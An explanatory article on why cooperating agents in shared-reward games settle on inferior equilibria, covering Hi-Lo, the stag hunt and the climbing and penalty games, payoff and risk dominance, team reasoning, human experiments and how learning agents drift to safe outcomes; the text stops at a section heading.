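# Why cooperating agents miss the best joint outcome, and what changes when each assumes its teammates play optimally

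## Shared-reward games, best replies and the joint optimum

A shared-reward game is a mathematical model of teamwork. Several agents (people, robots or programs) each choose an action without central direction, and all receive the same reward, which depends on their combined actions. Economists have studied such games since the 1950s as the theory of teams, with a firm's employees in mind. Computer scientists use them to model machines that learn to work together through reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by rewards.

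In a shared-reward game, no agent gains by cheating or holding back, since whatever is good for one is equally good for the rest. Yet the agents often miss the best joint outcome, even when each chooses sensibly given what it expects of the others. This failure has several causes. One family of methods tries to prevent it by having each agent choose as if its teammates will play optimally, which helps in some games and hurts in others. Telling these games apart requires a few definitions.

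### Games played once

Suppose *n* agents each choose an action from their own finite list, without seeing each other's choices. A joint action consists of one action from each agent. In general, each agent has its own reward for every joint action. The game has a shared reward if every joint action gives all agents the same reward. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) uses the older name, common-payoff game.

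Sharing a reward is a stricter condition than having similar wishes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that two agents who want the same prize do not share a reward if only one can win it. Two players on the same football team may also care which of them scores. Programs can meet the condition exactly, because a designer can give them all the same number to maximise.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a game played once, it assigns a probability to each action, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one. A joint policy π contains one policy per agent, and J(π) is its average shared reward. The agents draw their actions independently, so a joint policy cannot contain an instruction like "toss one coin and both follow it" unless they have a coin that both can see.

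Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everybody except agent i. Three definitions follow.

- A policy πᵢ is a best reply to π₋ᵢ if no other policy of agent i earns that agent more while π₋ᵢ stays fixed.
- A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's part of it is a best reply to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone.
- A joint policy is an optimum if no other joint policy has a higher expected shared reward.

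At an equilibrium, no agent can raise the shared reward by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium is a joint optimum only if changing several or all of the agents' strategies at once can't raise the reward either.

### Four reward tables

Four small games recur throughout the literature on this subject. In each table agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column.

Hi-Lo is the simplest. The agents earn 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if they differ.

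| Hi-Lo | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 |

Thomas Schelling introduced the game, and Michael Bacharach named it in the 1990s (Gold and Colman, 2018, *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*). Almost everyone who plays it chooses H, but it is surprisingly hard to explain in game theory why they are right to do so.

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each cell of its payoff table lists agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

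| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

When the agents choose differently, the hare hunter eats and the stag hunter does not, so this is not a shared-reward game. But both agents still rank the same outcome first. These numbers come from Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which studies all "no-conflict" games. In these games, which include shared-reward games as a special case, the same joint policies are best for every agent.

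Researchers have mostly tested learning programs on two larger games. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced them to show how learning goes wrong. In the climbing game, the single best cell is next to one with a much lower payoff.

| Climbing | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| b | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

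Suppose the agents start at (c, c), which earns 5. Agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to b, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to b. At (b, b), neither agent can improve the reward by switching alone. Reaching 11 requires both to switch to a at once, and if only one does, they incur the penalty of 30. So the game has two equilibria in deterministic policies, (a, a) and (b, b).

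The penalty game has two best cells, and a number k, zero or negative, that sets the price of confusing them.

| Penalty | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | k |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | k | 0 | 10 |

Its deterministic equilibria are (a, a) and (c, c), worth 10 each, and (b, b), worth 2.

Papers lay out the climbing table differently. This doesn't alter the game, but a remark about "agent 1's third action" can mean different things in two papers. Claus and Boutilier put the first agent's actions across the top. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, kept the numbers in that arrangement but put agent 1 on the rows, which transposes the table above and makes agent 1 the first to move away from (c, c). *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and *QSIM* (2026)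 list the rows in reverse order, with 11 in the bottom left corner. *QSIM* also counts the cell worth 5 as a local optimum, but it is not an equilibrium, since one agent can raise the reward to 6 by changing its action.

### Every optimum is an equilibrium

In a shared-reward game, the best joint policy is always stable, because no agent can raise the shared reward by changing its own policy alone. Emmons and colleagues call this point obvious and credit it to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who made it in 1972.

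Let π be an optimal joint policy, and suppose agent i switches to another policy π′ᵢ while the others keep to π₋ᵢ. The result, (π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ), is also a joint policy, so J(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π). Agent i's objective is also J, so it gains nothing by switching. The same holds for every agent, so π is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument relies on the shared reward when it treats the team's J as agent i's own. That step fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators earn 3 each, the highest total in the game, but either could get 5 by defecting. The argument still holds in the stag hunt, even though the rewards differ, because (Stag, Stag) gives each agent its highest reward.

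These finite games also always have a deterministic optimum. Randomising averages over the table's entries, and an average cannot exceed the largest entry. Anyone who has the whole table can find the optimum by reading through it once.

### An equilibrium can be far from the optimum

Not every Nash equilibrium is a joint optimum. In Hi-Lo, both agents earn 1 at (L, L), and if either switches to H alone, the reward falls to 0. So (L, L) is a Nash equilibrium, even though its reward is half the optimum.

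The loss from settling on (L, L) can be arbitrarily large. If the 2 in the table is replaced by any number M greater than 1, (L, L) still earns 1 and is still an equilibrium for the same reason, but it now earns M − 1 less than the best joint reward. A third equilibrium is worse still. If each agent plays H with probability 1/(M + 1), the other expects the same reward from H as from L, so neither gains by changing, and the average reward is M/(M + 1), which is below 1.

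*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out two game-theoretic ratios that measure this kind of gap, alongside their counterparts in reinforcement learning. The price of anarchy divides the best attainable total by the total at the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability divides it by the total at the best equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma the price of stability is 3, because the only equilibrium is mutual defection. In a shared-reward game with a positive optimum it is always 1, by the proof above, but the price of anarchy can be higher, and in the modified Hi-Lo it is M + 1. The only obstacle to the optimum in these games is therefore which joint policy the agents arrive at, not their incentives. This problem is usually called equilibrium selection.

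A proof that a search converges to an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Emmons and colleagues show that when interchangeable agents share one policy, and a search by small improvements brings that policy to a local peak, the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by deviating alone. But suppose both agents in Hi-Lo play H with the same probability p. Their average reward is 2p² + (1 − p)², whose slope is 6p − 2. Below p = 1/3 the slope is negative, so a search that starts there lowers p to 0 and stays at (L, L), which is a local peak and an equilibrium with a reward of only 1.

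### States, delayed rewards and Q-values

Most tasks take more than one move. A Markov game adds a set of states to the picture. At each step the agents observe the current state s, choose a joint action and receive a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and on the joint action. Rewards further off count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 five steps away counts as about 5.9. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted sum

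J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

A policy now gives probabilities for the agent's actions in each state, or after each history of play. The definitions of best reply, equilibrium and optimum keep their wording, and the proof still holds because the only property of J it uses is that all agents share it. Emmons and colleagues explain that any finite game with several moves can also be turned into a one-shot game, in which each "action" is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. The resulting table grows exponentially with the length of the game, so reading through it to find the optimum is impractical for serious tasks.

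Reinforcement learning works with estimates instead. A Q-value is a learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows an action in a given state. In a one-shot game there is no future, and the estimate is simply of the action's average reward. Claus and Boutilier use the plainest version of the update, Q-learning without states:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

After taking action a and receiving reward r, the learner moves its estimate for a a fraction α of the way towards r. With an old estimate of 4, a reward of 10 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. In a game with states, the learner moves its estimate towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, so the estimate includes future as well as immediate reward.

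An independent learner keeps one value estimate for each of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. A learner that can see what its teammates did may keep one for every joint action. For seven agents with six actions each, Matignon and colleagues compare 42 numbers per state with 6⁷, or 279,936. More importantly, the two kinds of estimate mean different things. In Hi-Lo, the Q-value of a joint action settles on a payoff fixed by the game, such as 2 for (H, H). An independent learner's Q-value for H settles on twice the frequency with which its partner plays H, and it drifts as the partner learns.

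### Four ways to lose reward

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" for any shortfall from the optimum among agents with identical goals. This is a convenient measure, but it covers failures that need different solutions. The word is more useful if it refers only to agents choosing parts of different plans.

Agents who settle on an inferior equilibrium have not miscoordinated in this narrower sense. At (L, L), their actions fit together and each is a best reply to the other, so neither agent can increase the shared reward by changing its action alone.

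Agents can do badly by mixing parts of two equally good plans. In the penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) are each worth 10, and a mismatch between a and c is worth k. If each agent chooses between a and c by its own coin toss, they match half the time and average (10 + k)/2. That is −45 at k = −100, and for any k below −6 they would get more from (b, b), which is worth 2. Matignon and colleagues observe that the problem would vanish at k = 10, where every combination of a and c is optimal, so having several optima is harmful only when they are incompatible. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in planning, a central controller that issues joint actions can pick either optimum and get its full value, whereas separate agents who each pick a component of some optimum can do arbitrarily badly.

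Tossing a coin can even be stable. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they both serve the same group. If each tosses a coin, they average 1.5, and neither can improve on that alone, because both destinations are worth the same when the other taxi chooses at random. With traffic rules, agents need to make the same choice rather than different ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now long superseded. One copy had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention would have worked if both copies had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of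 40 for copies without the special training.

A third kind of loss is failing to find the optimum while learning. It affects agents who do not know the payoff table and must learn it from rewards that change as their teammates explore. This disturbance grows quickly with the size of the team. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of *n* agents acts randomly with probability ε, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for ten agents at 10 per cent is 65 per cent of all steps. As a result, the cell worth 11 in the climbing game usually looks terrible long before any agent has reason to prefer it.

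The agents may also lack the information to carry out the optimum. Warehouse robots with a working network can follow one plan for the whole floor. When the network drops and each robot has only its own sensors, the best plan may require a robot to react to something only another robot can detect.

### No action is optimal by itself

Most of these losses stem from a difficulty that a single agent in a fixed environment never faces, which is that an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states for games in general that no policy is optimal in isolation, only as a best reply to what the others are doing.

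Garrido-Merchán holds one agent's action fixed to show that the other's best action in the stag hunt depends on it. If agent 2 plays Stag, agent 1 gets 4 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so it should play Stag. If agent 2 plays Hare, agent 1 gets 0 from Stag and 2 from Hare, so it should play Hare. An agent therefore needs a view about what the other will do, as it does in all three shared-reward tables. It doesn't need one in the prisoner's dilemma, where the same action is better whatever the other player does.

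How confident an agent must be in its partner before it should play for the best outcome varies a good deal between the games. Let q be the probability that the partner plays its part of that outcome. In Hi-Lo, H earns 2q and L earns 1 − q, so H is the best reply once q exceeds 1/3. In the stag hunt, Stag earns 4q and Hare earns 2 + q, so Stag is the best reply once q exceeds 2/3. In the climbing game, the threshold depends on what the partner does when it doesn't play a. If agent 2 otherwise plays c, then a is agent 1's best reply once q exceeds about 31 per cent. If agent 2 otherwise plays b, which brings the penalty when agent 1 plays a, the threshold is about 77 per cent. An agent that is 60 per cent sure its partner will play a should therefore play a in the first case but not in the second, even though the optimum is the same in both.

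To value its own action, an agent has to assume something about how its teammates will behave. It can average over what they have done so far, build a teammate model (an estimate of what they will do next), or assume that they will do whatever suits its action best. It faces this choice even when it knows the whole payoff table. In Hi-Lo, two perfectly rational agents can both see that (H, H) is the best cell, but H is the better action for each only if it expects the other to play H.

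## Why rationality alone does not pick the better equilibrium

In Hi-Lo, the payoff is 2 for (H, H) and 1 for (L, L), and both agents know this. Yet the three usual assumptions of game theory do not imply that either agent will play H.

- Each agent is rational: it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given what it believes the other will do.
- Each agent knows the reward table.
- Both facts are common knowledge, so that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

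Agent 1 should play H if agent 2 will play H with a probability above 1/3. Agent 2 is rational, so it will play H if it expects agent 1 to play H. Agent 1 therefore needs a reason to believe that agent 2 expects it to play H, and agent 2 can only expect that if it believes that agent 1 expects H in return. Lahno and Lahno (2014), in *Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination*, describe this as an endless regress. Each expectation depends on another, and the assumptions give neither agent an expectation to start from.

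More thinking time would not help the agents reach the better equilibrium. Two agents can each expect the other to play L, expect the other to expect this, and so on at every level. They then satisfy all three assumptions, but they play L and earn 1. The assumptions also permit the mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays H a third of the time, expects the other to do the same, and earns only 2/3 on average.

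Caring about the partner's reward does not help agents pick the better equilibrium. Gold and Colman consider agents who each maximise a weighted sum of their own reward and the partner's. In a shared-reward game the two rewards are equal, so no weighting changes the payoff table.

Another attempt to justify H assumes, for lack of evidence, that the partner is equally likely to play either action, but Gold and Colman reject this argument as a fallacy. Under that assumption, H earns 1 on average and L earns 1/2, so the agent plays H. But the partner can reason the same way, in which case it plays H for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The argument still gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, and it may describe how people with limited patience think, but it can give the wrong answer in games with more actions.

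### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this problem by adding a principle to the theory: rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a shared-reward game with a single optimum, the principle therefore selects the optimum. This is the answer everybody wants, but the principle assumes what it was supposed to explain, and Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary workaround.

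Harsanyi later gave it up, persuaded by Robert Aumann's argument about the stag hunt. Suppose the hunters can talk beforehand, and one promises to hunt stag. In the stag hunt table above, a hare hunter also does better if the partner goes for the stag, earning 3 instead of 2. A hunter who plans to catch a hare therefore has reason to make the same promise, so the partner learns nothing from it. Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo, because an agent who intends to play L wants its partner to play L too and has no motive to announce H. One message could therefore help a great deal in Hi-Lo, where the agents have reason to be honest but don't know what to expect of each other.

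Harsanyi and Selten's other criterion, risk dominance, concerns what an agent stands to lose if its partner departs from the equilibrium. It applies to games with two agents, two actions each and two strict equilibria, where an agent who deviates alone from either equilibrium does worse. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone.

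In the stag hunt, an agent who leaves (Stag, Stag) gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. An agent who leaves (Hare, Hare) gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. The product of the two players' losses is 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 4 at (Hare, Hare), so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant although (Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant. An agent should hunt stag only if its partner does so with a probability above 2/3, which is the loss at (Hare, Hare) divided by the sum of the two losses, 2/(1 + 2). In Aumann's version, two stag hunters get 9 each, two hare hunters get 7 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the other player gets 8, so the threshold is 7/8.

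This conflict cannot arise in a game this small when the agents share rewards. Suppose the two equilibria give rewards of A and B, with A > B, and the two mismatches give C and D.

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | A | C |
| Second action | D | B |

Both equilibria are strict, so A and B each exceed both C and D. At the better equilibrium agent 1 loses A − D by switching and agent 2 loses A − C. At the other, the losses are B − C and B − D. All four are positive, and since A is larger than B,

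(A − C)(A − D) > (B − C)(B − D).

A mismatch lowers both agents' rewards equally, whichever of them caused it, so reducing the mismatch reward increases the loss from leaving either equilibrium. The better equilibrium is therefore always risk-dominant. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a mismatch hurts only the stag hunter.

A conflict between reward and risk needs unequal rewards, as in the stag hunt, or a larger game. The climbing game shows the effect of a third action. If it had only the actions a and b, the proof would apply, and an agent should play a once its partner does so with a probability above 37/78, or 47 per cent. But c is safer than b for an agent that fears its partner will play b, because c earns 6 against b and never brings the penalty. With c available, agent 1 needs to be about 77 per cent sure that its partner will play a, even though no equilibrium in deterministic policies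 contains c.

A third agent can have a similar effect. Suppose three agents each earn 2 if all play H, 1 if all play L, 0 if exactly one plays H, and −10 if exactly two do. An agent whose teammates choose by coin toss expects −4.5 from H and −2.25 from L, so L is the better choice even though (H, H, H) is the best joint outcome. There are alternatives to Harsanyi and Selten's theory for games with many players, and *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares several of them on stag hunts of any size.

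### What noise selects in a population

Repeated play with occasional mistakes might select an equilibrium when reasoning cannot. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which the more successful action spreads while random mutations change some agents' actions. The mutations never stop, so no equilibrium is permanent, but as they become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at one equilibrium. In symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, this is the risk-dominant one. If both actions have the same worst-case payoff, it is also the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

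In Hi-Lo, a population settled on L switches to H when more than a third of it plays H by accident. The reverse switch requires more than two thirds to play L by accident. That takes twice as many simultaneous errors, so it becomes vanishingly rare by comparison. In the stag hunt the fractions are reversed, so the population ends up hunting hare. A symmetric shared-reward game with two actions gives the same reward for both mismatches, so the worst outcomes are always equal and noise favours the optimum, which agrees with the proof above.

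However, the wait can be so long that a large population that starts at L will, in practice, stay there. Suppose a population has settled on L, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of playing H by accident in each round, after which it returns to its best reply. With ten agents, at least four have to err in the same round to move the population to H, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. With a hundred agents, at least 34 have to err together, which happens about once in 3 × 10⁴¹ rounds.

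Log-linear learning, a rule economists proposed in the same year, leads agents to the optimum in shared-reward games of any size. In each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward that action would earn against the others' current actions. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and at a large β it almost always plays a best reply. In the long run, the agents play each joint action with a frequency proportional to exp(β × its shared reward). In the climbing game with β = 1, they spend 97 per cent of their time at the joint action with reward 11.

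Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, contrast log-linear learning with simpler rules such as repeated best replies. These rules also converge to an equilibrium in potential games, but it need not be the best one. Log-linear learning can leave a worse equilibrium because its agents sometimes accept a lower reward, but relying on such choices also makes it slow. Every route from (b, b) to (a, a) that changes one agent's action at a time passes through a cell worth 0 or less. At β = 1, when agent 1 plays c, agent 2 tries a about once in 550 revisions. At β = 5, which makes the final choice more reliable, agent 2 does so about once in 10¹³ revisions.

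Maddux and colleagues proved the first general bound on how many rounds the rule needs to come within a given distance of the optimum. The bound grows only polynomially as that distance shrinks, but exponentially with the number of agents. They argue that the exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because finding a nearly optimal joint action is NP-complete, that is, as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound grows polynomially with their number.

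These results depend on how the agents treat risk and on what they can observe. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) covers two-action games in which the action with the better worst case belongs to the poorer equilibrium. It proves that a single threshold in the players' attitude to risk determines whether noise selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium or the cautious one. Log-linear learning also requires an agent to know what its untried actions would have earned. Programs that learn only from the rewards they receive often drift towards safe actions instead.

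### Asking what "we" should do

In the theory of team reasoning, each agent asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" It finds the joint action that is best for the group, then does its own part. In Hi-Lo the best joint action is (H, H), so the agent plays H without having to work out what the other expects, which avoids the regress. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory from the 1990s on, drawing on earlier work on utilitarianism, and Natalie Gold has since refined it with Sugden and Colman.

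Gold and Colman distinguish two changes that team reasoning makes. The first replaces the agent's own payoffs with the team's, which makes no difference when rewards are shared. The second replaces the individual with the team as the unit that chooses. This solves Hi-Lo because the pair can choose (H, H), which neither agent can choose alone.

The method needs a unique best joint action. In the penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) are equally good, so an agent trying to do its part in the best plan can't determine which plan to follow. If the agents have no shared way to tell a from c, and k is below −6, their best choice as a team is to play b for a guaranteed payoff of 2.

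Bacharach also allowed for teammates who do not reason this way. Let ω be the probability that any given agent is a team reasoner, and suppose that in Hi-Lo everyone else plays L. The average reward is 2ω² + (1 − ω)² if team reasoners follow the rule "play H" and 1 if they follow the rule "play L", so "play H" is better only when ω is above 2/3. This threshold is higher than the one for an individual choosing a best reply. If team reasoners play H, an individual does better by playing H once ω exceeds 1/3.

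Lahno and Lahno work through this difference in a game of the same form. An agent that finds itself reasoning as a team member may conclude that, because it will play its part, the H plan is worth 2ω, which beats 1 when ω is above 1/2. But this leaves out the cases in which the agent itself fails to reason this way and plays L while its teammate plays H. When ω is between 1/2 and 2/3, every team reasoner who uses its private knowledge of its own state favours H, although the team would do better on average with L. Bacharach's team reasoner sets that private knowledge aside and chooses the rule that is best over all the cases. The best rule also depends on what agents do when they don't reason as team members. If they toss a coin instead of playing L, the H rule is better for every ω above zero.

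In Sugden's more cautious version, agents reason as a team only if they are assured that the others will too, for instance by a shared practice. In his later work, a convention counts as a solution if it leaves everyone better off than they could make themselves alone, so even (L, L) qualifies. Gold and Colman set this later version aside because it no longer singles out the better equilibrium.

An agent reasons as a team member only if it identifies with the team, and critics object that the theory assumes this identification without showing why it is rational. Bacharach treats identification as a matter of psychology. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, compare his view to the drawing that people see either as a goblet or as two faces, but not as both at once. He thought that a visible common interest makes people see a problem as "ours", and that a chance to profit by double-crossing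 the other makes this less likely. Shared-reward games offer no such chance. Sugden treats identification as a choice that rationality neither requires nor forbids. Susan Hurley held that an agent can rationally choose to act as part of a team when this serves its own goals better, but then it is unclear why the individual's goals should be the ones that count. Gold and Colman, who defend team reasoning, call the problems with proving identification rational "probably insuperable" and look to morality instead.

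The objection is right that team reasoning still relies on an assumption about the other agent. Team reasoning replaces the missing premise "the other will play H" with the premise "the other also thinks as a member of this team". The new premise is more useful because it covers every game with a unique optimum and does not have to be justified again for each game. It may also be easier to satisfy for programs than for people, because one designer can write the same question into every member of the team.

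Team reasoners would not necessarily spread by themselves. *The long-term viability of team reasoning* (Amadae and Lempert, 2015) models a population of team reasoners and individual reasoners who meet at random and play either Hi-Lo or a prisoner's dilemma. Team reasoners do well when Hi-Lo is common enough. But if the individual reasoners have settled on L, a newcomer who plays H never matches them. With the rewards used here, team reasoners cannot start to spread among individual reasoners who play H less than a third of the time, no matter how rare the prisoner's dilemma is.

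### Rival explanations

The main alternative keeps the individual as the one who chooses but drops the assumption of perfect rationality. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level just below. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each level replies to a mixture of all the lower ones. In Hi-Lo, level 1 plays H because, as explained above, H is the best reply to a partner who tosses a coin. Every higher level then plays H too. This avoids an infinite regress of expectations because level 0 chooses without predicting what anyone else will do.

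The result depends on how the lowest-level player is assumed to behave. In the climbing game, level 1 agents both play c, the best reply to a random partner, and get 5. At level 2, agent 1 still plays c and agent 2 switches to b, for 6. From level 3 upwards, both play b and get 7, never reaching the 11 available at (a, a). So a theory that explains success in Hi-Lo leads to the inferior equilibrium in this three-action game, whereas team reasoners would choose (a, a).

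Another old idea is that people coordinate on focal points, which are outcomes that stand out. Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Labels can break ties between plans with equal rewards, such as the two best plans in the penalty game. (H, H) surely stands out as well. But as Gold and Colman point out, this doesn't give an agent a reason to do its part in an outcome unless it expects the other agent to act on the same feature. People also don't simply pick whatever catches their eye. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) cite earlier experiments in which people who had to match each other's whole number tended to say 1, although 1 was not the favourite among people who could name any number they liked.

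Two further accounts link the partner's action to one's own. In social projection, a person expects others to choose as they do, and so expects a payoff of 2 from H and 1 from L. Most decision theorists call this irrational when the choices are causally independent, because choosing H does not make the partner choose it. Strong Stackelberg reasoning also leads to H, but does not require the player to believe that the partner will choose the same action. The player thinks the problem through as though the partner could foresee their choice and would give the best reply to it. In a shared-reward game this amounts to the optimistic assumption, because the partner's best reply to an action also gives the player the highest reward for that action.

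### Experiments with people

Nearly everyone plays H in Hi-Lo, so the game cannot distinguish a team reasoner from someone choosing the best reply to a partner who picks at random. Bardsley and Ule therefore tested a game in which the two would choose differently. Two people each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if not, both lose the larger of the two. The best joint outcome is (10, 10). But against a partner who picks at random, naming 10 loses 8 on average, while naming 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest average loss possible.

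In Amsterdam, 44 subjects each played once with a free human partner and once with a partner whose number a computer drew at random. With the free partner, 64 per cent chose 10 and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. Against a subject drawn from this group, choosing 10 won about 2.7 on average, and choosing any other number lost. Subjects replied poorly to the random partner, which weakens the test of the exact prediction. Only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3, and the most popular number was 1. But 68 per cent changed their number between the two conditions, so most did not treat a human partner as a random one.

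A second experiment, with 90 subjects, made the best number harder to find by requiring arithmetic. About half still chose it with a human partner. Every subject then also played with a partner for whom the computer picked the team's best number. Of the 35 who chose differently with the two partners, 26 went lower with the human. Some people evidently worried about whether their partner would work out the best number, though this was a small part of the pattern.

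Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that how often players chose the team's best option varied widely between games. They had 126 subjects in Trento play 18 games without feedback. In each game, two players saw three circles with payoffs and earned something only if both picked the same circle. In two of the games, both players received the same payoff when they matched. When the circles paid 10, 10 and 11, 96 per cent chose the 11. When they paid 10, 10 and 9, the team's best choice was the 9, because two people who pick between identical tens match only half the time and average 5. Only 13.5 per cent chose the 9, compared with the third expected from random choice.

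That result favours level-k theory, but other games in the set favoured team reasoning. In one, two circles paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, and the third paid 9 to both. Level-k reasoners above level 0 would never choose the third circle, but 69 per cent of the subjects did. Across all 18 games, the share of subjects making the team's choice ranged from 1.6 to 97.6 per cent. Team reasoning correctly predicted the direction of the departure from chance in 11 games, and level-k theory did so in 12. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning, depending on features of the game. Equal payoffs in the team's best outcome encourage team reasoning. Team reasoning is less common when that outcome looks worse than the alternatives, as the single 9 does beside two 10s.

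Small changes in setting also affect what people choose. Faillo and colleagues recount earlier experiments on games with four tens and one nine. Large majorities picked the nine in Amsterdam, while choices in Nottingham were spread about evenly. The Amsterdam subjects had also played games in which the odd one out was the obvious meeting point, which may have led them to pick the nine. People do not reliably follow Harsanyi and Selten's two criteria even when both favor the same equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a game with two actions in which one equilibrium was both payoff- and risk-dominant, yet only half the subjects chose their part of it.

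The most direct evidence against team reasoning comes from Lahno and Lahno. They put 103 subjects in Frankfurt into fixed pairs, with a staff member completing the last pair, and had them play Hi-Lo five times. The payoff was 5 for matching on red and 4 for matching on blue. All but one pair chose red together every time. Then, for a single round, a computer might force a player to choose blue, and the partner would not learn whether it had.

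| Who might have to play blue | Chance | Team's best plan | Free players choosing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 1/6 | Red | 81% |
| One player | 1/3 | Blue | 42% |
| Both players | 1/6 each | Blue | 67% |

In the last case the red plan averages about 3.6 and the blue plan yields 4, so a team reasoner should have switched to blue, but most of the free players stayed with red. In the middle case, both partners should have followed the same plan, but 54 per cent of the players who might have been forced, and then learned that they were free, chose red, compared with 33 per cent of their partners. Lahno and Lahno suspect that players acted out of habit and used private knowledge that a team reasoner would ignore. They suggest a cognitive hierarchy in which level-0 players repeat their earlier choice. The groups were small, with 20 people in the two-sided case, and neither the 42 nor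 the 67 per cent differs reliably from an even split. Five rounds of successful practice also gave everyone a good reason to expect red, which one-shot games like Bardsley and Ule's do not provide.

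## How learning agents settle on a safe but inferior equilibrium

The people in these experiments could read the payoffs before they chose, but learning programs usually have to find out what an action is worth by trying it. The result depends on what their teammates are doing at the time. Early in training, the teammates act mostly at random, so each agent first learns which action does best with a partner that acts mostly at random. In the climbing game, this leads both agents away from the optimum.

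### The path from 5 to 7

Suppose both agents try their three actions equally often. Their average rewards are as follows.

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | -6.33 | -6.33 |
| b | -7.67 | -5.67 |
| c | 3.67 | 1.67 |

Agent 1's average for a, for example, is (11 − 30 + 0)/3. This is ten points below its average for c, even though a is the only action that can earn 11. Both agents prefer c by a wide margin, so they start at (c, c) and earn 5.

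From there they follow the path of best replies described earlier. Agent 2 switches to b for a reward of 6, agent 1 then switches to b for a reward of 7, and both stay at (b, b).

The agents take these steps only as they explore less. Suppose each plays its favourite action, except that in a fraction ε of rounds it picks one of the three at random. While ε is above 12 per cent, agent 2 does better to stay with c, because agent 1's random tries of a bring a penalty of 30 if agent 2 is playing b. Agent 1 then faces the same risk, and does better to switch to b only when ε is below about 8 per cent. If exploration fades slowly, the reward therefore rises from 5 to 6 to 7, which looks like steady progress.

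Agent 1 would need to be about 77 per cent sure that its partner will play a rather than b before leaving (b, b) for a. If q is that probability, playing a earns 11q − 30(1 − q) and playing c earns 6(1 − q), so a is better than c only when q exceeds 36/47. Agent 2 needs slightly less confidence, 30/41 or about 73 per cent, because its own c earns nothing against either a or b.

Agents playing (b, b) experience nothing close to these figures. With ε at 5 per cent, the partner plays a in one round out of 60. If agent 1 tries a 60 times, it gets −30 about 58 times, 0 once and 11 once. An agent that averages its rewards will conclude that a is a terrible action, which is correct against this partner.

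### Independent and joint-action learners

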